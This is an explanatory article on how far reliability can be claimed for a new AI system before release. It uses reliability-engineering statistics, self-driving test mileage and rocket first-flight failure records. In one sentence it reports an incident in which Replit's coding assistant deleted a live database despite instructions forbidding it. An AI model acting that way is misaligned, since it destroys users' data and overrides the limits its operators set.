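# What reliability can honestly be claimed for a new AI system before it is deployed

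## What does it mean to claim a reliability for something that has never been used?

The usual definition of reliability is the "ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given interval, under given conditions" (*reliability*, 2015, in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary). The interval can be a length of time, a number of operating cycles or a distance, as long as whoever makes the claim names the unit. For a product that has been in service for years, an engineer can estimate reliability by counting failures and dividing by use.

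A new product has no record of use, so any reliability stated for it is a prediction. On release day, the developer of a new AI system has test results and perhaps a careful design, but no history of use by the people about to use it. Builders of aircraft, reactors and rockets faced this problem decades earlier, and most of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from them.

### The basic terms

The AI examples in the table concern an agent that changes airline bookings. An agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) connected to software tools so that it can act. The figures are only illustrative.

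| Term | Meaning | A car | A booking agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | An event, defined in advance, in which the system does not do what was claimed or does something ruled out | The engine does not start within ten seconds | The agent pays a refund that the airline's policy forbids |
| Exposure | The amount of use over which someone counts failures | Turns of the key, or miles | Customer requests, or tool calls |
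| Operating conditions | The users, tasks, settings and system version that the claim covers | A serviced car, above −20 °C | English-speaking customers, one model version, a fixed set of tools |
| Failure probability | The chance that one use ends in failure | One start in 2,000 | One request in 500 |
| Failure rate | Expected failures per unit of exposure | Two breakdowns per 100,000 miles | Three forbidden database changes per million tool calls |
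| Severity | How much harm a failure does | A late arrival, or lost brakes | A badly formatted date, or a deleted customer file |
| Confidence | How firmly the evidence supports the number | Reports from 20 owners, or from 20,000 | 50 trial requests, or 50,000 |

Whether to use a probability or a rate depends on how the system works. A reactor's protection system sits idle until something goes wrong, so its reliability is stated as the probability that it fails when called on. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) gives the example of Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant whose software-based protection system was allowed to fail on no more than one demand in a thousand. The original target was one in ten thousand, but the regulator accepted the looser figure after a study found the resulting risk tolerable (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001, *Modelling software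 design diversity*). Flight-control software runs continuously, so its requirement is a rate, on the order of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. A chatbot that answers separate questions is more like the reactor system, so a probability of failure per question suits it, while an agent left to work unattended overnight is closer to the aircraft and is better described by a rate.

Leaving out exposure, such as miles driven, can reverse a comparison. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) counted disengagements, or exits from autonomous driving mode, in California road tests of self-driving cars from December 2017 to November 2019. Waymo had 224 disengagements and Zoox had 58, but Zoox had 0.593 per thousand miles, about seven times Waymo's rate of 0.083.

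An average can mislead even when the units are right. Adams's *Reliability*, a short explanatory note from NASA, compares two products that both last 100 hours on average. The first has a constant failure rate. The second's failures cluster around 100 hours, with a standard deviation of 40 hours. For a ten-hour job, the first is 90.5% reliable and the second is 98.8% reliable.

Severity is harder to put into a number. Pan and colleagues estimate risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by the expected severity if one occurs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses the same product for AI agents, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high severity. On that scale, an agent that commits a low-severity violation in one task in a hundred scores the same as one that commits a high-severity violation in one task in four hundred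 (0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025 × 1), though few customers would regard the two as equal. A separate rate for each severity level is more informative. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because a system that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% can still have a good average.

Confidence here is a statistical term, unrelated to the confidence score that some AI systems attach to their own answers. In Adams's example, a full estimate would be 0.949, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.899 to 0.983. The 95% describes the method, which would produce intervals containing the true value 95 times in 100 if it were applied repeatedly. The interval accounts only for chance variation in the sample. If the testers chose the wrong mathematical model, or tested on requests unlike those customers make, the true value can lie far outside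 it.

### Three things stated together

Pan and colleagues hold that a reliability claim is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, a statement of the operating conditions (which they call the operational envelope) and documented evidence.

Without a definition of failure, the developer can decide after the event what counts as one. Pan and colleagues want the definition to cover unacceptable processes as well as wrong results, since an agent might arrive at the correct refund after opening a customer file it had no permission to open. They count it as a success when a system detects that it lacks support for an answer and passes the case to a person. More debatably, they count a correct answer reached through invalid reasoning as a failure. That is hard to apply to language models because, as Pan and colleagues acknowledge, the reasoning a model writes out can be a rationalisation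 after the fact. Outsiders can more easily check for failures defined by actions and results.

A reliability figure is meaningful only if the operating conditions are stated. Littlewood points out that the same computer operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that statistical models cannot predict reliability in one environment from test results in a different one. For AI systems, the conditions include the exact configuration. Pan and colleagues advise developers to record any change to a prompt, model, tool or policy and retest whatever it affects, because the old evidence may no longer apply.

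Finally, a reliability claim needs evidence. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, add that it needs an argument connecting the evidence to the claim, explaining why test results should carry over to real use. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them, all of which agents weaken. One is that evidence stays current. An agent that keeps a memory of past sessions is no longer the system that was tested a week earlier, even if nobody has updated it. Military command is an extreme setting, but the point about memory applies equally to a booking agent. The paper concludes that the record does not support broad claims about how a whole system will behave, but that narrow claims with stated limits remain possible if the methods behind them mature.

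### Capability and reliability

Most of the numbers that developers publish on release day measure capability, meaning how often a system solves the tasks in a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule). Reliability depends on how often a system fails in repeated real use, which can differ between two systems with the same benchmark score.

Suppose two agents each score 90% on a hundred tasks. Agent A always solves the same 90 and always fails the other ten, while Agent B has a 90% chance of solving any task on each attempt. If each agent attempts every task five times, A gets 90 tasks right on all five attempts, and B gets about 59 (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). Rabanser and colleagues measure outcome consistency as (2p − 1)² averaged over tasks, where p is the success rate on a task. On this measure, A scores 1, the maximum, and B scores 0.64. Users of A can learn which ten tasks not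 to give it, but users of B have to check every result.

Recent models show some of this pattern. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated runs and close variants of a question. The team built the exam from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the figures describe known weak spots better than ordinary use. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times per task on two agent benchmarks and found that agents able to solve a task often did not solve it every time.

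Both studies come closer to measuring reliability than a single accuracy score does, but neither measures real use. One of the two agent benchmarks consisted of 26 airline customer-service tasks, and real customers make a wider range of requests. A success rate also doesn't show what the failures look like. In one incident that Rabanser and colleagues cite, Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

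### Part failures and design faults

Things fail in two different ways. The first is by wearing out, as a bearing or a light bulb does. Safety engineers call this a random hardware failure. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Failures and Failure Classification*, following the international standard IEC 61508, defines it as a failure that occurs at a random time through some degradation of the hardware. The second is through a design fault, a mistake in the design, code or training that causes failure whenever certain conditions occur. The standard calls the resulting failure a systematic failure. According to Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014), only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the documentation can eliminate it.

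A spare is useful when parts wear out, because two bulbs rarely burn out in the same second, but a second copy of a faulty design contains the same fault. The European rocket Ariane 5 carried two inertial reference systems, which track a rocket's position and orientation. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board (1996) reported that they had identical hardware and software, in a design taken almost unchanged from Ariane 4. On the first flight, the active unit shut down because of a software error. The backup had already stopped for the same reason one 72-millisecond data cycle earlier, according to the chain of events reproduced in Linköping University's course materials, *Tema TTIT62*. The rocket lost guidance about 30 seconds after lift-off, and ESA's *Ariane 501 presentation of inquiry board report* (1996) attributed this to specification and design errors in the software. Pan and colleagues report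 that AI agents built on the same model also tend to fail together, so multiplying their individual failure probabilities makes the group look safer than it is.

If a design fault produces failure every time the conditions recur, it may seem odd to speak of probability at all. Littlewood's answer is that the fault is fixed but its triggering is not, since nobody knows which inputs will arrive next. Littlewood and colleagues picture every possible demand on a program as a point in a very large space. Some of the points make the program fail. If q(x) is the probability that the next demand is x, then

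failure probability = sum of q(x) over all demands x that cause failure.

Removing a fault removes some failing points from the sum. Moving the program to new users changes every q(x), the probability that demand x occurs, so a reliability measured at one site does not apply at another. In practice no one can list all the failing points, so testers have to sample demands and count the failures.

Software has no physical parts to wear out, and Littlewood and colleagues conclude that its failures always come from design faults, which they take to include errors in specification and configuration. AI systems run on machines that can break, but Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, consider hardware reliability a mature subject and are mainly concerned with the learned algorithms, which may fail on anything unlike their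 training data. A language model can also respond differently to the same input. Rabanser and colleagues turned off deliberate randomness wherever the settings allowed, but still expected some variation from causes such as rounding and server load. Each demand then has its own chance of failing, somewhere between zero and one, so q(x) has to be multiplied by that chance before summing. That chance is still a property of the design, not a hardware fault that a new processor would fix.

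### Why rockets, and how far the comparison goes

The first attempt to reach orbit with a new type of rocket is a good comparison for the release of a new AI system. These flights can be counted, and failure is usually obvious. Regulators have also defined failure in advance. For flight safety analysis, the US Code of Federal Regulations counts a failure when a vehicle does not complete a phase of normal flight, or when an anomaly could bring a stage or its debris down. Builders take great care before a launch because it is expensive and rarely allows a second try. For a vehicle with fewer than two flights, the same regulation requires the failure estimate to account for all earlier flights of vehicles developed in similar circumstances. Those earlier vehicles form a reference class, which provides a track record for a new vehicle that has none.

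The comparison has limits. A rocket type may fly a few dozen times in its life, whereas a popular chatbot handles more requests than that in a second, so its faults can be discovered, and can do harm, much sooner. A rocket's record also mixes design faults with random part failures, such as stuck valves and cracked welds. Finally, some users of AI systems deliberately search for inputs that break them, which raises q(x) in the sum above for exactly those inputs, whereas nobody is trying to make the rocket fail.

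### A vague claim made checkable

Consider a developer that announces: "Our booking agent is highly reliable, with 98% accuracy in testing." The statement contains a capability score, and no result in service could show it to be wrong. A checkable version might read:

> Version 3.1 of the agent, with its current prompt and tools, handles refund requests in English from this airline's customers. A failure is any refund that policy forbids or that is wrong by more than one dollar. We claim, with 95% confidence, fewer than one failure per 1,000 requests. To test this, we drew 5,000 requests at random from last quarter's traffic and ran the agent on them in a copy of the booking system. Staff checked the results and found one failure. The claim does not cover attempts to deceive the agent, and it no longer holds if the model, prompt, tools or refund policy change.

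The airline can audit a random sample of refunds in the first month and compare the result with the claim. It can also see that the claim doesn't cover customers who try to trick the agent into giving a refund.

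## How much can testing before release prove?

The booking agent's developer ran 5,000 test requests, saw one failure, and claimed that the agent fails less than once per 1,000 requests. A short calculation shows whether a test of that size is large enough to support the claim. The calculation is simplest when the test produces no failures.

### The rule of three

Suppose that every use of a system has the same failure probability, p, and that each test is an independent sample of real use. The system passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below p, a developer needs a result that a system with failure probability p would achieve at most 5% of the time:

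(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The numerator is about −3.0 and, for small p, the denominator is very close to −p, so

n ≈ 3/p

If a system passes n tests without a failure, the results support an upper limit of 3/n on its failure probability. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided they have treated more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death cannot rule out a death rate of 3%.

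By the same rule, 3,000 clean tests support a claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000 uses. The developer needs about 4,750 tests to support the same claim if one fails, and about 6,300 if two fail. The booking agent's 5,000 requests were just enough to support it.

The claim is less reassuring when people use the system heavily. At one failure in 1,000 uses, a system used a billion times a day could fail a million times daily. Flight-control systems are required to have no more than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Demonstrating that would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years on one machine.

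Good systems can also fail the test. A system that fails once in 3,000 uses has a third of the claimed failure rate, yet it has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 tests. To have a 95% chance of no failures in those tests, the developer needs a system that fails only about once in 58,000 uses.

### Claims of extreme reliability

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of 10 billion hours between failures, so testers with one copy would wait about 1.14 million years, on average, to see it fail. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, but the equipment was so expensive that they could rarely afford more than ten copies.

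Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, then looked at two possible shortcuts. One was to repair each fault as it appeared and extrapolate the improvement. They fitted a trend to data from six experimental programs and estimated how long testers would need to find the last fault that had to be fixed before each program met the requirement. The estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years, even on the generous assumption that the trend would continue.

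The other shortcut was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million executions, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion. At one execution per second, the chance of failure is then roughly one in 100 million per hour. Without independence, it could be as high as one in 100. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. Even a long test with no joint failures would not prove independence, because versions that fail together once in 10 million hours would probably show no joint failure in a century of testing.

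Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer should expect after watching a system run for a time t without failure. For an observer who starts with no view about the failure rate, the probability that the system runs for a further time s is

t / (t + s)

When s equals t, this is one half. A thousand hours without failure give even odds of another thousand, but only a 1-in-11 chance of another 10,000. For even odds of a billion more hours, the observer needs to have seen a billion already. This calculation is Bayesian: it starts from a prior and updates it with the test results. With this prior it also gives the 3/t limit on the failure rate, so Bayesian and frequentist methods agree here. A stronger prior can support a stronger claim, but then most of the support comes from the prior. In Littlewood and Strigini's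 example, an observer who wants to conclude from 1,000 hours of testing that the median time to failure is a million hours has to believe essentially that before the test begins.

Neither paper showed that critical software is unreliable. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell telephone switches, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. Strigini (2025) calls scheduled air travel remarkably safe. But he recalls Littlewood asking in the 1980s how Airbus could claim as fact that its aircraft met a requirement of one catastrophic failure in a billion flights. Years of service can provide evidence that nobody had before the first flight.

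The obstacle is also less severe for slower systems and more modest claims. Butler and Finelli's figure of 1.14 million years applies to software that takes ten inputs a second. Under the same requirement, a system that received one input a month would have an expected test time of 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can put a number on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say that how much reliability can be claimed depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it. They deny having set a fixed ceiling of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, though readers have often credited them with one.

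A booking agent is one of the easier cases, because its developer can run thousands of copies at once. Testing a claim of one failure in 1,000 requests takes only an afternoon of computing.

### Test miles for self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are a harder case, because road deaths are rare per mile and test miles accumulate slowly. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, uses the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as the human benchmark. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

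That distance would show only that the cars are no worse than human drivers, and only if nobody died. Kalra and Paddock also worked out the distances for less perfect cars and more ambitious claims, all at 95% confidence and for the same fleet:

| What the test has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the benchmark, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
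| The true rate to within 20%, if it equals the benchmark | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| A rate below the benchmark, with an 80% chance of detecting a 20% improvement | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

Google's whole test fleet drove about 1.3 million autonomous miles between 2009 and 2015. The benchmark, the US traffic death rate, also changes over time. It was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, and after decades of testing a car against that figure, the comparison would have been out of date.

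*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND, Mobileye and Volvo all used the Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection doesn't affect the figure of 275 million miles, which Kalra and Paddock derived from the same formula as the rule of three. It also matters little for the figure of 11 billion miles, because driving that far would involve about 99 deaths, enough for the bell curve to be a fair approximation.

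By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's minimum, but it gathered those miles after putting its cars into service. Waymo calls the record "retrospective validation" and judges readiness using a separate safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough. The miles are also a selective sample because, as Quartz (2026) notes, Waymo's cars keep to urban roads mapped in advance, whereas the national death rate covers every kind of road.

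### What the arithmetic assumes

The rule of three assumes that the tests sample real use, that they are independent, that the system stays the same and that somebody can recognise a failure. In a 2015 mailing-list message, the software-safety researcher Peter Bishop gave a formula for what happens if assumptions like these might be wrong. In the worst case, according to Bishop (2015),

expected failure probability = P(assumptions wrong) × 1 + P(assumptions right) × limit

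The 1 means the system always fails if the assumptions are wrong. After 3,000 clean tests, the limit is 0.001. If there is a 1% chance that an assumption is wrong, the total is about 0.011, eleven times the limit, and further testing cannot bring it below 0.01. Few systems fail every time, so the formula is pessimistic. Still, a developer who doubts the assumptions can soon gain more by checking them than by running more tests.

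**Tests that sample real use.** *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports an accuracy of 94%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and reports 86%. With the actual ratio of cats to dogs in Germany, about four to three, the accuracy would be 90.7%. Both testers marked the answers correctly. The errors came from the proportions of cats and dogs, so even a million pictures in those proportions would not have corrected them.

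Littlewood and Strigini called for representative tests of ordinary software in 1993, although Wiesbrock considers the need new to AI. They reported that some industrial testers had achieved this and that later use had confirmed the predictions. Sampling is harder for AI because a learned system has a further limit that its users cannot see. Hong and colleagues count the training data as part of the operating environment, so an object missing from that data lies outside the intended conditions even if it is common on the road. A new product also has no past use to sample. The booking agent's developer could draw on last quarter's requests, but customers wrote those to human staff and may ask a machine for different things.

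**Independence.** Suppose a developer writes 100 refund problems and has a language model reword each one 30 times, making 3,000 tests. If the wording never affects whether the agent succeeds, only 100 of these tests are independent, and the limit on the failure rate is 3% rather than the 0.1% the developer might report. If the wording matters somewhat, the limit lies between these figures, and the developer needs to measure how strongly results agree across rewordings of the same problem.

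Steps within a single task have a similar problem. An agent that misreads a booking at the start may make twenty wrong tool calls because of that one error. The chance of failure may also change during a session. Butler and Finelli noted that if it changes with time, testers have to put the system into a representative state for each moment of interest and test it there. For an agent that works overnight, 3,000 one-hour sessions without a failure are weak evidence of reliability in the eighth hour, when its record of earlier steps is long and may contain mistakes.

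Suppose the agent fails on request 2,000, the developer corrects the fault, and the next 1,000 requests are clean. The first 2,000 requests tested the earlier version, so only the last 1,000 count as evidence for the corrected one, and they support a limit of 3 failures in 1,000 requests. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no upper bound on how much worse it can make a program. The only way they saw to regain confidence was to run the repaired program for a long time without failure.

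With conventional software, a programmer can read the changed lines and argue that the rest of the program is unaffected. Wiesbrock points out that nobody can do this with a neural network, because no one knows what its individual parameters mean. Retraining the network to correct one answer can alter many others, and so can changing the prompt. A developer who rewrites prompts every week therefore has about a week to collect evidence on each version.

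**A reliable judge.** A clean test means only that whoever or whatever checked the results noticed no failure. If the judge misses a fraction m of failures at random, n clean tests support a limit of

3 / (n(1 − m))

A judge that misses half the failures doubles the upper limit that the tests can place on the failure rate. If it misses one kind of failure every time, the tests set no limit on how often that kind occurs. This could easily happen when a language model judges the answers of another model with similar training, since both may make the same mistake. A judge that wrongly rejects one good answer in 1,000 will also produce about three false failures in 3,000 tests, and somebody has to investigate each one.

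Butler and Finelli remarked that checking an answer often takes much longer than producing it. To test a claim of one failure in a million on 3 million answers, a person spending one minute on each would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years. Computers can check some results exactly, such as whether a refund matches a price table, but they are less help in deciding whether a medical answer left out something the patient needed to know.

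### Ways around the limit

Simulation is the most direct way to make up for a shortage of test hours. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that faster and cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. Such tests still leave doubt about the equipment that runs them and the means of recognising failure. Three million requests without a failure in a simulated booking system support a limit of one failure in a million. But if there is a 1% chance that the simulator omits something important, Bishop's formula gives a worst-case expected failure probability of about one in 100. Simulated customers pose a particular difficulty, because a language model playing an angry traveller will make only the kinds of request it has learned to make.

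Engineers also test things under harsher conditions than they expect in use. A bridge that holds 40 tonnes will hold 20, so one severe test gives evidence about a range of lighter loads. Conditions for software can't be ordered by severity in this way. Littlewood and Strigini observe that software failures come from unobvious combinations of events, and they regard stress testing as more of an aid to debugging than a way to measure reliability. The same caution applies to red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make an AI system misbehave. Each failure they find is useful, but a red team that finds none has shown only that the methods it tried did not cause one. To estimate a failure probability from that result, the developer would need to know how the team's attacks compare with what real users will try.

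Importance sampling tests hard cases more often, then corrects for the bias this introduces. Testers choose each case x with a probability r(x) that favours likely failures, then multiply each failure by q(x)/r(x), where q(x) is again the probability of x in real use. Wiesbrock's testers could have corrected their figures similarly by weighting the cats and dogs according to their actual numbers.

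Suppose 1% of refund requests involve two airlines, and the developer suspects that these are the difficult ones. A random sample of 10,000 requests would contain only about 100 of them. The developer instead tests 5,000 two-airline requests and 5,000 ordinary ones, and finds 50 failures, all among the two-airline requests. That is a 1% failure rate on 1% of requests, which adds one failure per 10,000 requests overall. The ordinary requests produced no failures, but 5,000 clean tests can rule out only a rate above about 6 in 10,000. Most of the remaining uncertainty therefore comes from the cases nobody suspected. The method saves a lot of testing when the developer already knows where the failures are, and very little otherwise. The developer also needs to know how common the two-airline requests are, because if they turn out to make up 3% of traffic, their contribution triples.

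Wiesbrock proposes a way to obtain such weights before release. Experts list the features of the operating conditions, estimate how often each occurs, and describe how they depend on one another, as temperature depends on the season. An algorithm turns this description into a full probability model, from which testers can draw representative cases and calculate how many they need. Wiesbrock demonstrates the method on automatic train operation, where the features include weather, signals and road crossings. The results are only as good as the experts' estimates and their list of features. The method is well suited to railways because an operator can count the crossings and look up the weather. It is much harder to list everything that people might type to a chatbot, and harder still to estimate how often they would type each thing.

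If none of this can demonstrate the required reliability, developers and regulators can settle for a weaker claim. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, accepts that testing cannot establish a low enough limit on the failure rate for avionics, and questions whether the software needs to be that reliable. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that some systems could enter service under a less stringent requirement, as long as people openly treat this as a decision about acceptable risk. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies and regulations that change as evidence comes in. Under all of these proposals, the public bears some of the risk while evidence accumulates.

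A developer may also point to its record with earlier systems. Littlewood and Strigini worked out how far this goes in the best case, where a method has produced n systems and all n met their reliability requirement. For someone with no other information, the probability that the next one will succeed is

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

If ten out of ten earlier systems succeeded, the estimated chance that the new one will fall short is still one in twelve. Even this estimate assumes that the new system resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

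## How often have new rockets worked on their first flight?

Rocket builders also have to decide which earlier systems are similar enough to learn from, but they have almost seventy years of launches to draw on. In most tallies of new rocket types, 44% to 50% of first flights failed. Among developers that had never had a successful launch, the failure rate is above 70%. The rate is about 10% in a NASA count that covers only experienced developers and includes second flights and new versions of existing rockets.

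### Counting from Sputnik

When SpaceX's first rocket, Falcon 1, crashed into the Pacific in March 2006, many people remarked that new rockets usually fail the first time. Day (2006), in *Our rockets always blow up*, checked this against Jonathan McDowell's launch log. Excluding Falcon 1, the first attempts to reach orbit by each family of rockets since Sputnik in 1957 included 25 successes, two partial successes and 21 failures, a failure rate of 44%, or 48% if the partial successes count as failures.

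Day counted rockets by family, so the list includes Thor Able but not its relatives Thor Agena and Delta. This rule was hard to apply consistently, and the list includes both Scout, which failed, and a later version, Scout D, which succeeded.

A week later, Hill (2006), in *First flight success isn't the whole story*, objected that Day had mixed rockets developed from scratch with rockets based on missiles. Atlas B reached orbit on its first attempt, but it was an improved Atlas A, a missile that took three tries to fly properly. Hill traced nine of the 25 successes to earlier missiles or rockets. Excluding those nine leaves 39 first flights, of which 21 (54%) failed. That correction goes too far, because Hill looked for earlier versions only among the successes. Thor Able, which failed on its first flight, also had a missile as its first stage.

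The Space Review's *First flight facts* argues that the earliest flights are a poor guide to modern ones because almost nobody then knew how to build a space rocket. It counts first flights from January 1980 to March 2002, including only rockets that were not directly derived from an existing one. Of these 29 flights, 14 (48%) failed.

So leaving out the early years did not lower the failure rate. Day's list shows little change over time either. 12 of its 26 first flights before 1980 failed (46%), as did 9 of 22 from 1980 onwards (41%).

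### New rockets from new companies

The US Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses commercial launches, compared new and experienced developers in its *Guide to Probability of Failure Analysis for New Expendable Launch Vehicles* (2005), using launches worldwide from 1980 to 2002. Developers that had never launched successfully had 8 failures in 11 attempts, while experienced developers had 5 in 18. To count as experienced, a developer needed at least one earlier rocket with an estimated failure probability of 33% or less. If experience made no difference, new developers would do this badly by chance only about 2% of the time.

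The Space Review article gives failure rates of 73% for novices and 33% for experienced companies, which works out at 8 in 11 and 6 in 18. Its count therefore differs from the FAA's by one flight by an experienced developer. Neither source explains the difference, but it may come from how they define failure. The Space Review article counts cases where a working satellite ended up in a poor orbit, whereas the FAA is concerned with failures that could endanger people on the ground.

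A later draft circular, the FAA's *Probability of Failure Analysis*, has a larger count. The draft is undated, but it cites conference papers from October 2024. The FAA found 19 failures in 67 flights, or 28%, among the first two flights of new vehicles by new operators. It divided these flights into three risk groups by whether the operator had built a rocket before and whether the vehicle used a brand-new engine. The highest-risk group had 10 failures in 14 flights, the medium-risk group had 4 in 27, and the low-risk group had 5 in 26.

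To see whether the groups differed, the FAA added half a failure and half a success to each group's count and plotted the resulting probability distributions. The highest-risk group's curve barely overlapped the others. The other two overlapped so much that the FAA did not consider them separate categories, and the "low" group had failed slightly more often than the "medium" one. Together they had 9 failures in 53 flights, or 17%. Trying several groupings on the same data can exaggerate the differences between groups, but the highest-risk group's 71% failure rate is close to the 73% for newcomers in the 2005 guide.

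### New versions of old rockets

The lowest failure rate, about one in ten, comes from Cross and Vesely's *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* (2018). They found 15 failures in 151 first and second flights of new rockets from 1980 to 2017. They counted a rocket as new if its design was completely new or significantly modified, such as with a new engine, a different upper stage or another arrangement of strap-on boosters. They included only developers with at least five successful launches, and pooled first and second flights because the two had failed about equally often.

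The vehicles in the chart are American, and many are closely related. Atlas 5 appears in nine versions, whereas Day counted it once. Falcon 9 appears only from version 1.1 onwards, because SpaceX had not yet had five successes when the original version first flew. A developer adding two boosters to a proven rocket can reasonably start from an estimate of one in ten, but a new company with a new engine can't. AI developers similarly have to decide whether a release is a new system or a new version of an old one.

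Two published tables based on Seradata, a commercial database of space launches, cover only new types of rocket. Seradata's *Analysis and Data* (2013) lists 11 failures among 22 "brand new" rockets since 1990, although three of the 22 are versions of Ariane 5. Slingshot's *ISAR Spectrum maiden failure* gives 18 failures in 40 first flights between 2010 and March 2025, but its table lists only 39 rockets, so one success is missing. It also leaves out China's Kinetica-1 and Long March 6A, which both first flew in 2022.

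| Source | Period | What it counts | Failures | Rate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 1957–2006 | First orbital attempt of each rocket family | 21 of 48 | 44% | 33–56% |
| The Space Review | 1980–March 2002 | First flights of rockets not directly derived from another | 14 of 29 | 48% | 34–63% |
| FAA guide | 1980–2002 | New rockets, developers with no earlier success | 8 of 11 | 73% | 48–89% |
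| FAA guide | 1980–2002 | New rockets, experienced developers | 5 of 18 | 28% | 14–47% |
| Seradata | 1990–October 2013 | First flights of "brand new" rockets | 11 of 22 | 50% | 33–67% |
| Slingshot | 2010–March 2025 | First flights of new types | 18 of 40 | 45% | 33–58% |
| FAA draft circular | Not stated | First two flights, new vehicles by new operators | 19 of 67 | 28% | 20–38% |
| FAA draft circular | Not stated | The highest-risk group of these | 10 of 14 | 71% | 49–86% |
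| Cross and Vesely | 1980–2017 | First two flights, experienced developers, modified models included | 15 of 151 | 10% | 7–15% |

The intervals come from Wilson's formula, a standard method for small counts. For an observed failure rate p in n flights, it gives

centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)

where z is 1.645 for a 90% interval. For Slingshot's count, p is 0.45 and n is 40, so z²/n is 2.706/40, or 0.0677. Then

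centre = (0.45 + 0.0338) / 1.0677 = 0.453

half-width = (1.645 / 1.0677) × √(0.00619 + 0.00042) = 0.125

and the interval runs from 0.328 to 0.578, or 33% to 58%. For their own count, Cross and Vesely give limits of 1 in 16 and 1 in 7, which are close to the ones in the table.

The formula assumes that the flights are independent and have the same chance of failure, and neither assumption is quite true. Nine versions of Atlas 5 share much of their hardware, so the 151 flights contain less information than 151 independent flights would, and the true interval for the NASA count is wider. The overall rate of 45% also combines newcomers with established builders, who fail far less often, so it may describe few individual rockets well.

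### Partial failures and claimed successes

Europe's Ariane 6 first flew in July 2024. It reached orbit and released several satellites, but the upper stage could not restart for its final burn and stayed in orbit with two capsules still attached. Slingshot's table marks the flight as a failure. Payload's *Q1 2025 Global Orbital Launch Attempts by Country* (2025) calls the rocket's next launch its "first fully successful" one, which suggests that the debut was a partial success. Counting the debut as a success would lower the failure rate since 2010 from 45% to 42.5%.

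Under the US regulation, a missed engine burn can count as a failure even when the satellites reach orbit. The FAA distinguishes this kind of failure from a failed mission. A rocket can deliver its satellite but drop debris outside the planned area, or it can fly perfectly but carry a satellite that does not work. The draft circular also allows partial scores, such as half a failure and half a success, when a fault could have destroyed the vehicle in an earlier phase but did not.

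Companies have an incentive to define success generously. Spectrum, built by the German company Isar Aerospace, lifted off from Norway on 30 March 2025. After about 21 seconds, the first stage began to overcorrect its steering. The safety system shut down the engines, and the rocket fell into the sea and exploded. Slingshot reports that Isar's chief executive, Daniel Metzler, said the launch "met all our expectations" and called it "a great success", citing the ignition, the lift-off and 30 seconds of flight.

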